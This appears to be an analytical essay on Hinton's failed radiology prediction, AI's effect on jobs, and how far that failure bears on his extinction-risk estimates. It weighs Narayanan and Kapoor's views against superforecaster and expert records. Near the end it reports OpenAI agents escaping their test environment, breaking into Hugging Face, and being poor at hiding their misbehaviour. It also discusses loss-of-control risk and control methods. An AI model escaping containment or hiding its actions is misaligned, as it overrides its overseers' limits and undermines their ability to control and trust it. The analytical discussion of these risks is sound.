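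AI's weak performance outside tests is probably the main reason it hasn't replaced radiologists over the past decade. If AI saved few hours overall, hospitals had few hours to cut, regardless of the law or how elastic demand was. Radiology therefore offers little reassurance, because we have hardly begun to see whether the law and elastic demand can protect jobs when AI does save many hours.

### Whether displacement is only late

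Hinton now says he was early, and others have offered more definite timetables. *The John Henry Generation*, a 2025 AuntMinnie opinion piece, predicts that AI will start as a second reader, especially for high-volume and after-hours work, and then read some scans more autonomously, first in settings such as overnight work. It predicts that the workforce will start using systems that need minimal human oversight within one to three years, or by 2028.

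A first decade without job losses is only weak evidence against this view. A technology that has saved little time for ten years can still save a lot soon after, especially when general-purpose imaging models have only just begun to appear in journals. But the view needs dates, because without them it is compatible with any number of radiologists in any year.

Changes in the number of training places might show what employers expect before they cut existing jobs. In *AI‐assisted automation will reduce the need for medical physics trainees*, a 2026 debate about a related hospital profession, Junyi Xia argues that if AI lets each physicist do more, departments will need fewer trainees and entry-level staff. Radiology programmes, by contrast, offered a record number of training places in 2025. Hospitals were evidently not planning for a collapse in demand for radiologists, though their expectations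 could prove wrong, as Hinton's did.

If the displacement of radiologists has only been delayed, radiology is an early case of what will happen elsewhere, and its slow start gives other workers little reassurance. Workers in less regulated occupations with more standardised work could be displaced much faster.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from places that let AI report scans without a doctor. If the law is the main thing protecting radiologists' jobs, hospitals there should soon hire fewer radiologists than similar hospitals elsewhere. If radiologists' other work protects their jobs, they should spend less time reading scans and more time on consultations and procedures. If AI is still too weak, hospitals will probably let it report only easy scans without a doctor, or stop doing so after too many errors.

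Europe has a small version of this experiment. Healthcare in Europe describes Oxipit ChestLink, a product with European approval that identifies normal chest X-rays, reportedly with 99.9% precision, so that radiologists can concentrate on the rest. No figures seem to have been published on how it has affected radiologists' employment. Because it handles only normal chest X-rays, even good figures would be weak evidence about CT or MRI.

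If elastic demand is the explanation, scan volumes should rise faster at hospitals where AI has shortened the wait for a report than at hospitals with similar patients where it has not. If displacement is only delayed, radiologists' hours per scan should fall each year as AI spreads, even while rising demand offsets the effect on employment. Hours per scan are therefore a better early warning of displacement than the number of radiologists.

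### What radiology implies for other jobs

Gans thinks radiology is informative because it looked so vulnerable to AI. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, which may die of something other than gas but whose survival means the air is fine. Since radiologists are thriving, he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere.

Radiology is a guide to other jobs only if AI affects them under similar conditions. The legal barriers West describes protect radiologists from pressures that other workers face, and so does an ageing population that needs more scans every year. West therefore denies that radiology gives any reason to dismiss research finding that AI has already lowered wages in other occupations, or arguments that it will lower them further.

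West goes a little too far, since plenty of other work also requires a licence or exposes someone to a lawsuit. Radiology is a reasonable guide to much of medicine, and perhaps to parts of law and engineering where a professional must sign off on the work. It is a poor guide to translation or advertising copy, where clients don't need anyone's permission to use AI, can often tolerate a mistake, and may not want twice as many words when the price halves.

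## What the failed prediction says about trusting AI pioneers, including on existential risk

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used the radiology prediction to attack Hinton's warnings about human extinction. Huang told *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, that Hinton's predictions had all failed and that his 10% figure had no scientific basis, the South Korean outlet NewsTomato reported in *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026). 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) reports that Huang gave the example of Hinton predicting that radiologists would be completely replaced within five years and telling medical schools to stop admitting students. Hinton had not said either of these things in quite those words.

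Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists is good evidence that his achievements in computer science give him no special authority on what AI will do to society. People also conclude from it that extinction is less likely than he says, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

Arjun Byju, the trainee radiologist who wrote in The New Republic, hints at the conclusion about extinction, and Huang nearly states it outright. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have argued for it. Their main essay on extinction forecasts doesn't mention Hinton or radiology, and its reasoning counts against the inference.

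### Who the experts are

Hinton knew what neural networks might learn to do, but not what else affects how many radiologists hospitals employ. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in 2022 about this neglect of domain experts.

In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their distrust to forecasts about the technology itself. Industry leaders had changed their minds about whether larger models would keep getting better. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they concluded that trusting such forecasts was folly, because the leaders were "not significantly better informed than the rest of us" and had vested interests.

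The point about interests doesn't apply well to Hinton, since he left Google to speak freely about the risks. It applies much better to Huang, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. That estimate is no more scientific than Hinton's 10%, and it is far more confident.

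Huang also partly supports Hinton, though he seems not to notice. In the same remarks, he said that AI can analyse scans better than humans can, while a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients. If so, Hinton was right about the technical half of his forecast, which was the half he was an expert on.

A forecast of extinction also depends partly on a technical question, whether machines will become much more capable than people, and Hinton's opinion on that deserves some weight. But it depends too on whether companies and governments will keep control of those machines, and he has no special authority on that.

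### Hinton's estimate

On 9 September 2026 Hinton told BBC *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Secure What Is Already Here*). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and who put the chance above 10%. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps 10 or less.

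A month later he gave the Guardian a figure of 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Together, the two figures imply that at least half of the risk falls in the next ten years.

Hinton doesn't claim to have calculated any of this. He said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to make a good estimate, but also that a figure of 1% would be silly. These statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how to estimate a risk can't easily rule out 1%. Answering Huang in the *Guardian* interview, he said that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but not to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 2%.

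### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody, however eminent, can support such an estimate well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

A forecaster might use past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. These past cases are called the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which the business can tolerate. For human extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event differs somewhat from past ones, but they think extinction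 by AI differs too much to support a numerical estimate.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this method rests on shaky assumptions and doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

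That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts (mostly on geopolitics), spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

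| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among the superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Hinton's 10% estimate would have been high even among the AI experts, and it covered a much shorter period.

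Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can also signal membership in the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the numbers. That may be a sound rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

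### Why a track record doesn't settle it

A forecaster who can't explain a probability might still point to past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with an example in which two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large set of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

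The two forecasters differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%, and only slightly there. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's expected advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast. Luck has a much bigger effect. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). To detect F's advantage, that must fall well below one ten-thousandth, which takes about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

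These figures are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Tests using only rare events would need even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable". But nobody has a record of hundreds of forecasts about events that resemble human extinction, so a good record on elections or wars is weak evidence of who is right on AI.

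### What one failure can show

Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept success on other questions as evidence that superforecasters are right about extinction. It would be inconsistent for them to treat Hinton's single mistake about radiology as evidence that he is wrong about extinction, and they don't do so.

Suppose someone put the existential risk from AI at 2%, then raised their estimate to 5% because Hinton was worried. If the failed radiology prediction convinces them that Hinton's opinion is no evidence either way, they should go back to 2%. They should go below 2% only if Hinton is more likely to raise the alarm when the danger is small, and one bad forecast about hospital jobs doesn't show that. Someone who never relied on Hinton's opinion has no reason to change their estimate.

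The kind of mistake Hinton made is more informative than the fact that he made one. He went straight from what a machine could do to what would happen to radiologists, and missed most of the steps in between. Someone forecasting extinction could repeat this mistake by going straight from very capable AI to the end of humanity, without considering how people would respond. That possibility is a reason to examine each step of the argument, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is sound.

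Hinton's timing errors have also gone in both directions. His radiology prediction was too early, but he now thinks his older dates for dangerous AI were decades too late.

West, who stressed radiologists' legal protection, also calls the 2016 remark offhand. An offhand remark is weaker evidence of someone's considered judgement, and Hinton revised this one within months. But he called his forecast "completely obvious" in front of a professional audience. West's defence does little to support the extinction figure, because Hinton gave that in interviews too, while saying that nobody knows how to work it out.

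### Whether governments can still use the numbers

In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), the American conservative site Townhall uses the episode to argue against regulation. It asks why anyone should trust less informed people who call for sweeping bans if Hinton can be so wrong about a field next to his own. But if AI is that hard to predict, people who are sure that bans are unnecessary should be less confident too.

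A reader made a similar objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, where they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. It's a good question, because they only promise to argue for the claim later. Until they do, it is as much a matter of judgement as the numbers they reject.

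The forecaster Molly Hickman has replied that probabilities can inform policy even when they are uncertain. Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies some view of how likely the danger is. A rule that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save, in expectation, about 24 million of today's eight billion people on the AI experts' median estimate of 3%, and about three million on the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If the rule is cheap, it is worth adopting on either estimate.

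Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this sort of calculation. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development, so a guess ends up supporting a drastic policy. A second reader pointed out that a government also needs to know how much a given rule would reduce the risk, which it can't learn from an overall probability of doom. The "tenth" in the example above is as much a guess as the 3%.

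Still, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. A government needs a range to apply this advice, so their dispute with Hickman is narrower than their title suggests. Both sides agree that policy shouldn't rest on a single number, but they disagree about how much a rough range can justify.

### Who has forecast AI well

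Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who must rely on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The record on recent AI progress counts against that preference. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

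Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. But Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

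In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%). The worst miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So "almost everyone" is too strong for 2025, though the errors Epoch AI describes still lean towards underestimating progress.

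Todd's results count against the claim that industry leaders are no better informed than everyone else, at least about what AI will soon be able to do. They also weaken the case for preferring superforecasters. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that the superforecasters of 2022 made their estimates before ChatGPT, badly misjudged the growth of computing power, and had earned their reputation by forecasting short-term political events.

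But Todd scores mainly capabilities and revenue, not job displacement or extinction. In his one passage on employment, he says that most forecasters expected no large effects by now and that there have been none. The forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics were therefore about right on jobs, which fits Narayanan's view that predicting what AI can do is not enough to predict what will happen to workers. Faster progress should probably raise the superforecasters' extinction estimates somewhat. How much depends on whether their estimates were low because they thought powerful AI was far away or because they thought people would keep it under control.

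### Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. In April 2025 they presented their view, that AI is a normal technology, as a median outcome and gave no probabilities. That is consistent with their doubts about such numbers, but it makes their record harder to score than Todd's.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The group has the better record on speed so far. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*. But Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change in employment has held up.

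Over the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had corrected part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

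The mistake about precautions is the most telling because it concerns how organisations behave, the subject on which Narayanan and Kapoor had faulted AI researchers. Hinton had left hospitals out of his forecast, while they had considered the companies but trusted them too much. If one failure were enough to dismiss a forecaster's other warnings, it would also be enough to dismiss Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances.

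They still think much of their framework has held up. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, as they would expect if dangers grow gradually. The incidents fit that view, but a few visible cases can't show that every dangerous system will be as bad at hiding its misbehaviour.

They are less relaxed now than they were in 2024. They agree with the AI safety community that technical and policy measures against loss of control are urgent, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also propose standards for how AI companies are run, to pace development. But they still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather deal with specific dangers one at a time, starting with cyberattacks. They are cautiously optimistic that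 methods of control can keep up with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough in them.
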